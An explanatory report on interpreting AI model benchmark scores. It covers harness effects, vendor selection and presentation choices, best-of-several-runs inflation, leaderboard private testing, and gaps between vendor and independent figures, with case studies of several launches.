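Four of the models also did the larger set, which gives twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model. Eight were precise enough to show that a difference of more than 5 points is unlikely. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, although Claude Code begins every step with about 20 times as much text in instructions and tool descriptions.

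Anthropic's model didn't do much better in Anthropic's harness, either. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the other tasks, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead, which could be chance. A DeepSeek model in DeepSeek's own harness also scored within the range of the other three harnesses. These results cover only two vendors, but they are a reason not to assume that a model always does best in its vendor's harness.

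This was also true of tasks other than fixing bugs. With one DeepSeek model on 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two of the harnesses. On a set of 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks and held that lead in both runs, but the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A buyer who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

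Liu and Han found a likely cause for the Qwen result. Every harness limits the length of a single reply. When Qwen hit the limit in Claude Code, the harness prompted it to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts ended with a reply cut off. Of those, 33 failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased the passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits the explanation but isn't quite conclusive.

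The harness often had a bigger effect on cost. GLM-5.3-Flash cost 3 to 4 times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks passed. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about the same in every harness. A harness that sends less text at each step won't necessarily cost less, because it may need more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

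### What 0.3% of the variance means

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar experiment in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They ran three downloadable models in the mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi harnesses on 642 tasks from a repaired edition of another coding benchmark. The figures in brackets are the number of tasks solved out of the 51 hardest.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
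| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

Dan and colleagues then split up the variance, a measure of how much outcomes differed across all the attempts. The task accounted for 32% of it, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between individual attempts.

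The harness's 0.3% share corresponds to a 3-point difference between the averages for OpenCode and Pi, most of which is due to Inkling. The model's share is also tiny, although the averages of the best and worst models in the table are more than 8 points apart. Both shares are small because whether an attempt passes depends almost entirely on the particular task and luck. The study supports the view that the model mattered more than the harness, by a factor of about nine on this measure. But the choice of harness may still matter to a buyer of Inkling, which solved 32 of the hardest tasks in OpenCode and only 21 in Pi.

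High scores also limit what the study can detect. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 passed at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which leaves little room for a good harness to help. Token use could vary more, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in Pi.

### A wider range of harnesses

Both coding studies used a few well-made harnesses. *Harness-Bench* tests ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, including many office workflows. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Each combination ran only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be partly luck.

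One weak harness, Nanobot, explains part of the spread. It had the lowest score with six of the ten models. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores ranged over 6.6 points across all seven harnesses, but only a little over 3 points without Nanobot. Running Sol in Nanobot also cost about three times as much as running it in OpenClaw, another of the seven, and produced fewer fully correct results.

Codex, OpenAI's own harness, gave OpenAI's models no particular advantage on these tasks. Sol scored 69.8 in Codex, its second-lowest result, and 73.1 in OpenClaw. Sol did get its best result in Codex on a separate set of tasks with images and other media, but that set has only 26 tasks.

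The choice of harness matters more to a buyer who needs complete work. GLM-5.3's average scores in Codex and OpenCode were less than 2 points apart, but it got everything right on 22.3% of tasks in Codex and 35.8% in OpenCode. The researchers also tested whether picking a different harness for each model improves results, using some of the tasks to choose the harnesses and the rest to check the choice. Compared with using one good harness for every model, this raised the share of fully correct tasks by about 2.6 points and barely changed the average score.

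Harness-Bench also explains why Qwen's performance collapsed in Goose. Qwen kept trying to call a tool named "read" or "read_file", which OpenCode has and Goose doesn't. After this error, other models opened the files through Goose's command line instead. Qwen sometimes recovered too, but then didn't go on to write the required files.

Qwen3.8-27B did best in OpenCode on Harness-Bench but worst in OpenCode in Liu and Han's study. The two studies used different tasks and software versions, but the reversal may come from a single setting, the limit on reply length. Harness-Bench set it to the maximum each model supports, which would have prevented many of the cut-off replies that Liu and Han found.

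### When the harness matters

These findings are more consistent than they look from the headline numbers, because the large differences mostly occur when a harness doesn't provide something the model needs and can't easily replace. On ARC-AGI-3, the model lacked a record of what it had worked out. Qwen lacked a familiar tool in one study and room to finish a reply in the other. Liu and Han cite an especially clear case from Zheng and colleagues, in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a coding benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

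Once a harness supplies these basics, extra features seem to add little. On a coding task, a command line is enough for the model to read files, edit them and run tests. The files also provide a kind of memory, because the model can reread its half-finished work. The screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game shows where the pieces are but not what the model has concluded about the rules, which is probably why losing the history did so much more harm there. In Liu and Han's study, mini-SWE-agent ran out of space for the conversation on 11 of 45 hard tasks with one model, but the model also failed most of those tasks in the other two harnesses.

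Much office work is closer to coding in this respect, since a spreadsheet or draft report preserves most of what the model has done. A long investigation with few written results is closer to ARC-AGI-3. A firm that wants an agent to trace a discrepancy through hundreds of emails should find out what its harness keeps and what it does when the conversation gets too long. Compaction can itself lose information. Harness-Bench found that Nanobot sometimes replaced a tool's result with a compaction notice before the model had seen the result.

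How much the harness matters also depends on the strength of the model. Models with higher average scores on Harness-Bench tended to vary less from one harness to another, and Inkling was the weakest of the three models in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 study. So a firm that plans to save money by using a small model should be more careful about the harness. But a strong model can't work around everything, as Astra's 17.5% at Low effort shows.

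A harness can also distort a comparison by doing the model's work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test of collecting trade records from an unreliable online source. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8. The grader was also faulty because it checked the form of the submission but not whether the records were correct. When the researchers gave the work back to the models and graded the records themselves, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1.

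A standard harness therefore doesn't guarantee a fair measurement of the model. It can hold every model back, or do so much that the differences between them disappear. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also found that the four harnesses supplied with tau-bench, the customer-service test, changed one model's score by up to 0.267 on the same scale, enough to change the ranking of models. A tester could reasonably have called any of the four standard.

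### Which score to use

The best figure for comparing models comes from a standard harness, with a check that the harness isn't severely limiting one of them. A good check is the same model's score on the same tasks in its vendor's harness. If the two scores are a few points apart, the standard harness is probably adequate. If they are tens of points apart, as with Astra, the buyer should find out what the standard harness leaves out before trusting the ranking. By the same rule, a buyer considering an upgrade from Sol to Astra should compare 62.7% with 7.8%, or wait until someone tests both models in the adapter on the same games.

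A firm buying a finished product such as Codex or Claude Code should consider that product's score and its cost per task. The score should be for the version the firm is buying, because a vendor's coding product and chat assistant can use the same model but handle tools and long conversations differently.

A firm that will connect the model to its own software needs the score from the harness most like that software. For Astra, that means asking the developers whether the software keeps the model's reasoning between steps and uses compaction. If it does, the adapter score is the better guide. If it doesn't, the model may perform as poorly as the standard score suggests, and turning on those two settings may be cheaper than buying a better model. A regulator who wants to know the most a model can do should look at the best result from any harness, including ones like AVO.

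Launch tables often don't name the harness. OpenAI, for example, reported Astra 10 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench without naming the harness. On Harness-Bench, the gap between the best and worst harness for one model was usually 5 to 10 points, so a poor harness for Fable could account for much of Astra's lead. The difference between two good harnesses would more likely account for 2 or 3 points. A buyer should ask OpenAI which harness each model used and, until it answers, treat the lead as a reason to shortlist Astra but not to exclude Fable.

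## Weighing the vendor's choices and incentives

A vendor can make its model look better than it is without publishing any false numbers, because it chooses which tests to run, how to run them and which results to publish. It also has good reasons to choose in its own favour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, points out that high scores win customers and can help a company hire engineers and researchers, and that OpenAI may go public in 2027. Eriksson and colleagues add that companies use benchmarks to attract investors, and they cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on an ARC-AGI test. They also say that a developer gains more from releasing a new model than from testing one carefully.

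### Six choices

| Choice | How it can help the vendor | What a buyer can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Show the tests on which the model does well | Tests that rivals report, or that the vendor reported last time |
| Model version | Test a version that most customers can't get | The exact name of the version on sale |
| Effort level | Report the most expensive setting | Score and cost at the setting the firm will pay for |
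| Rivals | Leave out a strong rival, or use worse conditions for it | Who tested the rival, and how |
| Run | Report the best of several | The number of runs, and whether the score is an average |
| Author of the test | Write a test that suits the model | Whether outsiders can see the tasks |

OpenAI opens its launch post for GPT-6 Astra by calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and citing scores of 98% to 100% on three tests. The full results table, further down, has 40 rows. Claude Fable 5.1 has a score in 17 of them and beats Astra in two: Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (65.0% to 57.2%), and Artificial Analysis' combined index (65.7 to 61.2). OpenAI deserves credit for printing both results, but readers who stop at the opening won't learn that Fable leads on the index, the broadest measure in the post.

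The choice of model version can change a lead just as easily. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but only Fable was on general sale. R&D World (2026) lists Mythos at 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable at 84.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4%. Anthropic led by 4.6 points with the restricted version and 0.9 points with the public one, and it published both scores. In the Astra post, OpenAI chose against its own interest on two tests by filling the Fable column with Mythos scores, which gave Astra a harder comparison.

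Scores for rivals are harder to check, because a vendor may test the other models itself or copy figures from elsewhere. Google says in its *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash that it takes rivals' scores from their makers' own reports unless it notes otherwise. For Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google used results from rivals' highest reasoning settings where it could find them, which favors the rivals.

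Astra leads Fable 5.1 by ten points on AutomationBench, but OpenAI seems to have copied some of the figures from Anthropic. Its scores for Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 are identical to those in Anthropic's own launch table, which the software company Vellum reproduces. The comparison is therefore probably between a test run under OpenAI's conditions and one run under Anthropic's. But the two tables differ little on GPT-5.6 Sol (18.1% in OpenAI's, 19.6% in Anthropic's) and Fable 5 (17.4% and 17.1%), which makes it less likely that the conditions explain the whole ten points.

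Test conditions can also reverse a ranking. Google's headline score for an early model, Gemini Ultra, was 90.0% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The article *Google Gemini benchmarks vs GPT-4* points out that the 90.0% came from a more favourable method. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the method used for GPT-4.

Finally, the vendor may have written the test. At least nine of the 40 rows in the Astra post come from OpenAI's internal tests, and only four of those nine include a rival's model. Internal tests can reduce the risk of contamination, and OpenAI built one from software flaws that were at most three months old for that reason. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the test. A buyer can take these scores as OpenAI's account of how Astra compares with Sol, but should give them little weight when choosing between vendors.

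### The best of five runs

Suppose that a model averages 80% on a benchmark over many runs, and that luck moves single runs up and down with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About two-thirds of runs then land between 78.5% and 81.5%. The vendor does five equivalent runs and publishes the highest. If the runs are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of five is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, which adds

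1.163 × 1.5 ≈ 1.7 points

The vendor will therefore publish about 81.7%, on average, for a model whose true score is 80%. It will publish less than 80% only if all five runs fall short, and the chance of that is about 3% (0.5⁵).

Now suppose a rival's model is exactly as good, and the rival publishes its only run. Each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, and five belong to the first vendor, so that vendor's model comes out ahead five times in six.

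Most of the gain comes from the first few runs. Picking the best of two runs adds 0.8 points, the best of ten adds 2.3 and the best of twenty adds 2.8. The gain is also proportional to the standard deviation, so a vendor can gain most on short or erratic tests. Averaging the five runs removes the bias and cuts the standard deviation to about 0.7 points. Google averages several trials on its smaller benchmarks, and Meta's *Llama 4* reports the same practice on two tests with especially variable results.

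OpenAI's rule is to publish the highest score from any effort level, which can have the same effect when effort makes little real difference. Astra's six ARC-AGI-3 scores in the adapter average 98.3%, and OpenAI published the highest, 99.9%. According to Forlini, an earlier draft for journalists had 98.6%, which matches the score at Max effort.

### Edits to the Astra launch post

OpenAI published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. It first told Fortune that the cause was a software bug, then that it was an internet outage, and finally that it couldn't disclose the reason but the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it. Fortune's Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed. Some had changed again by the next evening, and a later version of the post restored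 most of the original scores.

| Score | First copy | Changed to | Later version | First change favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | Astra |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | Sol |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% | Astra |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | Astra |
| Sol, internal ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | Sol |
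| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | Astra |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | Anthropic |

The change to FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, mattered most for the comparison with Anthropic. Astra stayed at 97.6% throughout, but its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from 9.8 points to 19.6, then fell to 14.6. Nearly all of these percentages fit a set of 41 problems. If the test is that small, Fable's drop from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of four problems.

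The hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes things up, fell for both OpenAI models at once. That looks more like a change in the test or the grading than a lucky run for Astra. The edit also shows that comparing two rates by difference and by ratio can give opposite results. Astra's advantage over Sol shrank slightly in points, from 8.0 to 7.4, but grew as a ratio, with Sol's rate going from about three times Astra's to nearly five times.

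The changes on HealthBench Professional helped Anthropic. OpenAI had run the Claude models on that test itself, so it could have left the lower scores in place.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. The company said it had made fixes so that the scores would be its best estimate of the performance customers can get. Different research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team, which publishes them.

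Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, were more critical. They said a company can rerun tests under different conditions in very little time, and that doing so is "better for their marketing". They also complained that OpenAI's system card gives hardly any detail on the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the edits. He said the model version, settings, harness and grading are usually all still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

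Chen's reading explains the edits better than a plan to inflate Astra's scores does, because some changes helped rivals and OpenAI reversed the two that helped Astra most. Noise alone is a weaker explanation, since scores returned to exactly their original values, which suggests that OpenAI was switching between results it already had. Reuel and Hardy worry that a company with several defensible results, as OpenAI seems to have had, can choose the one it prefers.

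OpenAI's treatment of Sol on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, is harder to defend. OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. In a footnote to the later version, it attributes the 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns that real customers wouldn't face, and says Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits. Yet OpenAI put the 5.5% back in the table, where Astra's 39.0% looks about seven times as good as Sol's score instead of about three and a half times.

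A buyer should save a dated copy of any launch table it relies on and check the page again a week or so later.

### Llama 4 on the chat leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta promoted its new model Llama 4 Maverick with a score from a version that the public couldn't download. The score came from LMArena, a site formerly called Chatbot Arena and now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings that work much like those in chess:

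chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

In its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, Meta gives a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That rating put the version second on LMArena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) explains that it fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting. LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena tested the Maverick that people could download, it came 32nd.

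The public model's 32nd place makes it look worse than it was. The Decoder notes that the differences between ratings were often small, and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the public model 15th of 101 on a general capability index at its release.

LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed reports of uneven quality on services that were still setting the model up. His denial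 doesn't address the main complaint that the score came from a different model.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports both remarks, but adds that LeCun had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. So a flattering score can hurt a vendor if people find out how the vendor got it. Meta's current page for Llama 4 has no LMArena score.

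### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the site of letting a few large vendors test many private versions of their models and publish only the best. They combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 vendors. They also sampled live comparisons between January and March 2025 to find the private versions, and identified 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google.

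This is the same problem as in the best-of-five calculation, except that the luck comes from voters' choices. To test it, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling the site. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Private testing also gives vendors the visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. When the researchers raised the share of the site's data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test designed to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A vendor could therefore climb the ranking without making its model much better at a buyer's work.

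Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The simulation of the gain from private testing is less convincing than the experiments. In one place the researchers report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing twenty.

Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in that simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of comparisons. Arena also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. It added that any vendor may test as many versions as capacity allows, and it had helped Cohere test nine.

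Arena has the stronger argument about how much vendors gain from luck, because the luck that got a version chosen doesn't carry over to votes cast afterwards. But the overlapping margins of error don't refute the researchers, since noise is what produces the gain when a vendor picks the higher of two scores. More votes also can't fix the problem with Llama 4, where voters really did prefer a version that customers couldn't get.

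The site has since closed much of that gap. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) began labeling a score provisional if the vendor had tested more than ten versions at once. The label stayed until 2,000 new votes came in after release. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models. By the following spring, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied a "preliminary" label to any score based on pre-release votes, however many versions the vendor had tested. A vendor that wants a listing before the official release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

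Arena's newest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets vendors test several versions, with no stated maximum, and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a cap, perhaps three versions at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. A buyer can rely on an Arena rating more than in early 2025 if it no longer has the preliminary label. However, the rating still measures which answers visitors prefer, and an accounts department may have other priorities.

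### What a missing score means

When a vendor leaves out a benchmark, buyers have some reason to suspect a bad result, but usually a weak one, because most benchmarks appear in only one developer's announcements.

Suppose that good and bad results are equally likely, and that a vendor leaves out 80% of its bad results and 50% of its good ones. The chance that a missing result is bad is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%, up from 50% for any result. A vendor that has reported the benchmark at every earlier launch is less likely to leave out a good result. If it would do so only 10% of the time, the chance that a missing result is bad rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. Even then, the vendor may have dropped the benchmark because its models had reached the maximum score, so the buyer should check whether rivals still report it.

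A rival's score is often missing for a more ordinary reason. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because those models refuse most of the questions. The refusals matter to a laboratory that needs answers to such questions, though they don't show how well Fable understands biology. The Astra post includes only one Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with scores in eight of the 40 rows, so the post is little help in choosing between OpenAI and Google.

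If the missing test resembles the firm's own work, the buyer can ask the vendor for the score and the reason for leaving it out. Until the vendor answers, the score is unknown, and the buyer shouldn't rank the model as if it had failed.

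## Comparing vendor figures with outside figures

A buyer usually has to look for outside figures, because vendors seldom include them. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight of the reports include a third-party evaluation, and 22 copy some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

### Where the figures agree

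Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, with its own results for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The standard error in the last column measures how far Epoch AI's score could be off by chance.

| Model | Developer | Epoch AI | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
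| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No difference is larger than one standard error, and a difference must be about two standard errors to be statistically significant. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed.

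This is good evidence that developers don't greatly exaggerate their GPQA Diamond scores. Epoch AI found no sign that they had inflated them by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer. Even Llama 4 Maverick passes this check, although Meta had advertised it with a chat rating from a different version.

Small exaggerations could still go undetected. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a developer's score would have to be roughly 4 to 6 points too high before the test flagged it. Six of the seven scores that developers published themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. That could easily be chance, or it could come from settings that slightly favor the model.

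GPQA Diamond is also one of the easiest tests to reproduce, because the model needs no tools or files and grading only requires an answer key. Agreement on this test is weak evidence that scores would also agree on tests in which a model works through many steps, or for the other models these developers sell. It doesn't rule out contamination either, since a model that had memorised the answers would score just as well when Epoch AI tested it.

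### An average gap of five points

Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which supports research on AI safety and governance, made a broader comparison of self-reported and independent scores (*About This Project*, 2026). In 194 cases where the same model had both kinds of score on the same benchmark, the developer's score was on average 5.0 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) also reports no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

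Some large gaps between vendor and outside scores pull up the average, so subtracting 5 points from every vendor score would be a mistake. SPAR's *How We Built This* gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The page calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0 points. But the gap is in line with Epoch AI's results for the same test.

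The matching is also rough. A language model matched the names of models and benchmarks, and it judged whether the testing methods matched when testers hadn't published them. Donahue's own audit lists 27 problems. Artificial Analysis supplied nearly all the outside scores in the database (5,031, against 176 from Epoch AI), so if its settings understate some models' performance, the developers of those models would appear to have exaggerated.

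The 5-point average is therefore a reason to look for an outside figure, but it is little help in judging any particular score. To judge one, a buyer has to find out why the two figures differ.

### o3 and the model on sale

In one well-known early case, the vendor and the outside tester used different versions of the model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, where other models managed about 2%. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said at the announcement that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do far more work on each problem. When Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, tested the o3 that customers could use, the model solved about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* explains that OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound.

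Both figures can be correct, but only the lower one is for a version of o3 that customers could buy. That score was still about five times the previous best, so o3 was a large advance.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, made by the data company Scale AI. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI ran every model in the SWE-Agent harness at launch. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and reportedly 55.4% in Claude Code. The harness is the obvious explanation for the gap, and Zhang and colleagues use these scores to argue that harnesses often matter more than models.

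But the 55.4% is hard to trace. Zhang and colleagues took it from a page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, and the current version of Morph's page (2026) no longer includes it. Quesma (2026) lists it as self-reported. Other testers got lower scores for the same model:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, run by Scale AI | 45.9% |
| Claude Code, run by a competitor | 49.8% |
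| Cursor, run by the same competitor | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2, run by a nonprofit | 51.4% |
| Auggie, run by its own maker | 51.8% |
| Claude Code, self-reported | 55.4% |

The competitor is Augment Code, which sells Auggie. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports Augment's results on all 731 tasks. Augment had a reason to want Claude Code to score low, so its figure isn't neutral either.

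In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes a plain harness that gives the model only a command line. CAIS also hid each project's history, where an agent could otherwise find the published fix. Opus 4.5 still scored 51.4%, almost the same as the 51.6% that CAIS lists as Anthropic's own figure.

This makes 55.4% look like the outlier. If Augment's score for Claude Code is right, switching from Scale's harness raised the score by about 4 points, not 9.5. That would undercut the argument by Zhang and colleagues, who compared the 9.5 points with a 4.9-point spread among six leading models in Scale's harness, because a 4-point harness effect would be smaller than that spread.

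Scale's 45.9% may be a little low. Its margin of error is 3.6 points, and the top of that range is just below Augment's figure. Claude Code may also be at a disadvantage. According to SWE-rebench, another coding leaderboard, it may pass some steps to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in which case its score isn't purely a score for Opus.

CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in two harnesses, which shows more clearly how much the harness contributes. The model scored 50.5% in Terminus-2 and 54.7% in Codex, while OpenAI reported 57.7%. The harness therefore accounts for about 4 of the 7 points between CAIS's lower score and OpenAI's. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% in Terminus-2 and 52.1% in Codex, while OpenAI reported 52.4%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of that gap.

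An outside score can also be higher than the vendor's. CAIS got 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, while Anthropic reported 53.4%. GPT-5.4 leads Opus by 4.3 points on the vendors' figures, but Opus leads by 6.2 points in CAIS's standard harness. Opus still leads by 2 points when only GPT-5.4 gets its own harness, but that gap is too small to show which model is better.

Scale's leaderboard puts GPT-5.4 ahead of Opus, 59.1% to 51.9%, but this doesn't settle the comparison either. Morph points out that Scale ran GPT-5.4 in a newer harness, mini-swe-agent, and Opus in an older one. Until March 2026, mini-swe-agent left the project history visible to the model, and Scale hasn't said whether it used the repaired version.

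### The same index score for Astra and Sol

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra shows large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, including on AutomationBench, but Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its Intelligence Index. These results are compatible because the post reports many tests on which Astra improved, while the index averages a set of tests that OpenAI didn't choose.

The Next Web reports that Astra, whose average was unchanged, gained about 80 Elo points on long office tasks and lost about as many on another test of economically valuable work. It also got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

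OpenAI and Artificial Analysis both measured how often the models make things up. OpenAI's rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra, excluding the temporary edits that Forlini found. Artificial Analysis's fell from 92% to 51%. The improvement is probably real, since two testers found it with different questions. But the rates are so far apart that the tests must be counting different things, so 4.2% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Astra's statements about a firm's own business will be false.

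The index is most useful to a firm that already has Sol. Astra costs 75% more per task at maximum effort and has the same average score. The upgrade makes sense if the firm's work is like the tests on which Astra gained. The firm should also check the index version, because Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version the next day.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body within NIST, unrelated to CAIS. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

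CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so it was probably running the model properly. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests. These are CAISI's own scores:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 74% | 79% |
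| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% |

The last three tests weren't in DeepSeek's report. CAISI had committed to its list in advance, so V4's poor results weren't the reason it picked them. Two of the three use tasks that aren't public, so contamination may have raised V4's scores on public tests. But V4 also fell behind on the hacking challenges, which are public, so it may just be weaker at that kind of work.

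The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI weights its tests. It counts five subject areas equally, so one test of abstract puzzles has as much influence as three mathematics tests together. A firm that needs help with scientific calculations could reasonably treat V4 and Opus 4.6 as close, but one that wants an agent to rewrite old software should take the lag seriously.

CAISI came to a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding at the time, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on that benchmark, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

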